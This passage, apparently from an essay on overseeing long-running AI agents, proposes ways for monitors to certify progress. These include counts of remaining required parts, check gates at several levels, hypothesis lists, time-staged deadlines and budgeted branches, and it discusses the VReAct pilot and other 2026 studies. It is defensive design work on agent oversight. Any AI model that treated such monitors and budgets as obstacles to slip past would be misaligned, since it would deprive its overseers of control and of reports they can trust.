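ECT's verdict covers only completion, but its contract could also supply a rank. The rank would be the number of required parts without an accepted claim, which starts at a fixed value and reaches zero when the answer is complete. The company could set a time limit for reducing that number, exactly as it did for the modules.

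### A check for each level of the task

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) checks an agent's work at three levels: the single step, the way the steps fit together, and the original request. At each level, an ordinary program called a gate checks the work first, and a language model can then judge whatever the gate accepts. Each level allows a fixed number of rejections, so every run must end with either an accepted answer or a refusal that identifies the level that failed. The company would learn more from that refusal than from an alarm at action 600.

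Their pilot ran a small language model 47 times on five questions that each required facts from several texts. Two versions without checks each failed to answer in all ten of their runs. Half of those runs reached a limit of 12 steps, and the rest, which had no limit, repeated the same tool call until the provider cut them off. A version with gates answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Its second pass over the questions exactly repeated the first, so the result amounts to correct answers on four of the five questions. Gates also produced eight of the nine corrections, without extra use of the model.

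The pilot doesn't show that the gates caused the improvement, because the versions with gates also blocked repeated tool calls. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this blocking alone might have prevented the endless repetition.

Adding a planner to the version with gates cut correct answers to one in ten runs. In one example, a step that should have found a region's explorer received a person's name from the step before. Every intermediate answer passed its own check, but the chain was wrong, and the pilot had no check on how the steps fitted together. The twelve modules could likewise pass their own tests but fail when combined, so the company could count a test of the complete program as a thirteenth item. The bound would then be (13 + 3) × 40 = 640 actions.

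### Research with no list of subtasks

Nobody can list in advance the steps needed to answer an open research question. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left an automated research agent running overnight and found that it had completed 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%. A monitor can certify both figures if it runs the performance test itself, and it can also enforce a budget. But the number of experiments measures activity rather than progress, because all 37 may be versions of the same poor idea.

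A list of competing hypotheses gives a better measure of progress. Suppose the agent is investigating why a nightly report takes six hours, and engineers have listed eight possible causes. Before each experiment, the agent records which causes each possible result would rule out. The rank is the number of causes that remain, and the monitor can limit how long the agent goes without reducing it. If the agent can add at most four causes to the list, the rank can fall at most twelve times.

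This requires the agent to use what it finds. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes research agents that keep collecting and summarising papers without revising their hypotheses, and proposes requiring them to record what changed after each piece of evidence. A program can check that the record exists and that the agent followed its own rule. An expert has to judge whether a result rules out a cause, and whether the true cause was on the list. If the agent correctly rules out all eight causes, the rank is zero, but the report still takes six hours and the company knows only that the cause is something else.

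*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) recommends keeping the signals that guide the search strictly separate from the final validation. The agent can use a rough score to choose its next experiment, but a discovery must pass a protected test that the agent has not seen to count as real.

### Results that arrive weeks later

When results are slow to arrive, the monitor can set a deadline for each stage in days instead of actions. For an agent that orders parts, the company might allow one day for quotes, three for the manager's approval, one for placing the order and 28 for delivery. Within 33 days, either the parts arrive or an alarm sounds. Waiting causes no false alarm, and the harness only has to wake the agent occasionally to check. Deng uses this approach for long computing jobs, which run in the background while a scheduler checks on them.

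The stages certify the process, but the company may care about a later result. Suppose an agent changes a website so that more customers stay for a year. After a week, a monitor can certify that half the visitors see the new version and that the agent chose them at random and stayed within budget, but not that more customers will stay. An early measure such as return visits may help, but a person has to decide whether it predicts the result well enough to justify continuing.

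### Work that must look worse first

Replacing the date library could break six modules at once, which would exceed the allowance of three. The company could raise the allowance, but that would also let an agent that is only breaking things break more modules before exceeding it.

Automated research systems often avoid the problem by keeping only strict improvements. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) notes that this rule forces any agent to search greedily, because the system discards every step that looks worse. It suggests developing several candidates in parallel and reserving part of the budget for long shots. *FML-bench* (2026) starts with the strict rule and switches to several branches when improvement stalls. It hypothesizes that greedy search works well when improvements are easy to find, and broader search when they are rare.

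The company can do the same with a separate copy of the program, called a branch. The agent may open at most two branches and spend at most 120 actions in each, while the clock on the main copy is paused. Modules may break freely inside a branch. When the agent finishes a branch, the harness merges it only if its rank is lower than the main copy's, and otherwise discards it. This raises the bound to 600 + 2 × 120 = 840 actions.

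A monitor can certify that the exploration stayed within its budget and that the main copy did not get worse on the tests. Halfway through a branch, it can't determine whether the date library is nearly finished or the idea was bad from the start. If the agent asks for another 100 actions, an engineer who understands the library has to decide whether to allow them.

### Whether a full specification is already the solution

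One objection is that a specification detailed enough to certify every step would take as much work as the task itself, because specifying what a program does for every input is close to writing the program. In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, the specifications averaged about 12,100 words per chain, for about 8,200 lines of code changes, and language models wrote them from existing tests. Even so, a model that re-examined the failures attributed about one in six to a hidden test that was stricter than its specification or contradicted it.

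The usual reply is that checking often takes much less work than doing. Finding two prime numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed pair with one multiplication. In the same study, a check cost about a tenth of a cent in computing, while the agent's work on a typical chain cost between $6 and $17. These figures leave out the cost of writing the tests, which is what the objection is about, but the company pays that cost once and can use the tests on every attempt.

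This reply suits the conversion job unusually well because the company already has a complete specification in the old program. It can run the old and new modules on every record it holds and compare the results, including for the dates that the original tests missed. Nobody has to write down the right answers, though the comparison covers only those records, not every possible input.

The reply is weakest for a goal like "grow this business", which doesn't specify anything to check. The company can give the agent a narrower goal, such as getting 100 paying users by June while spending no more than $350, and certify progress towards that. Somebody still has to judge whether reaching the narrower goal would be good for the business.
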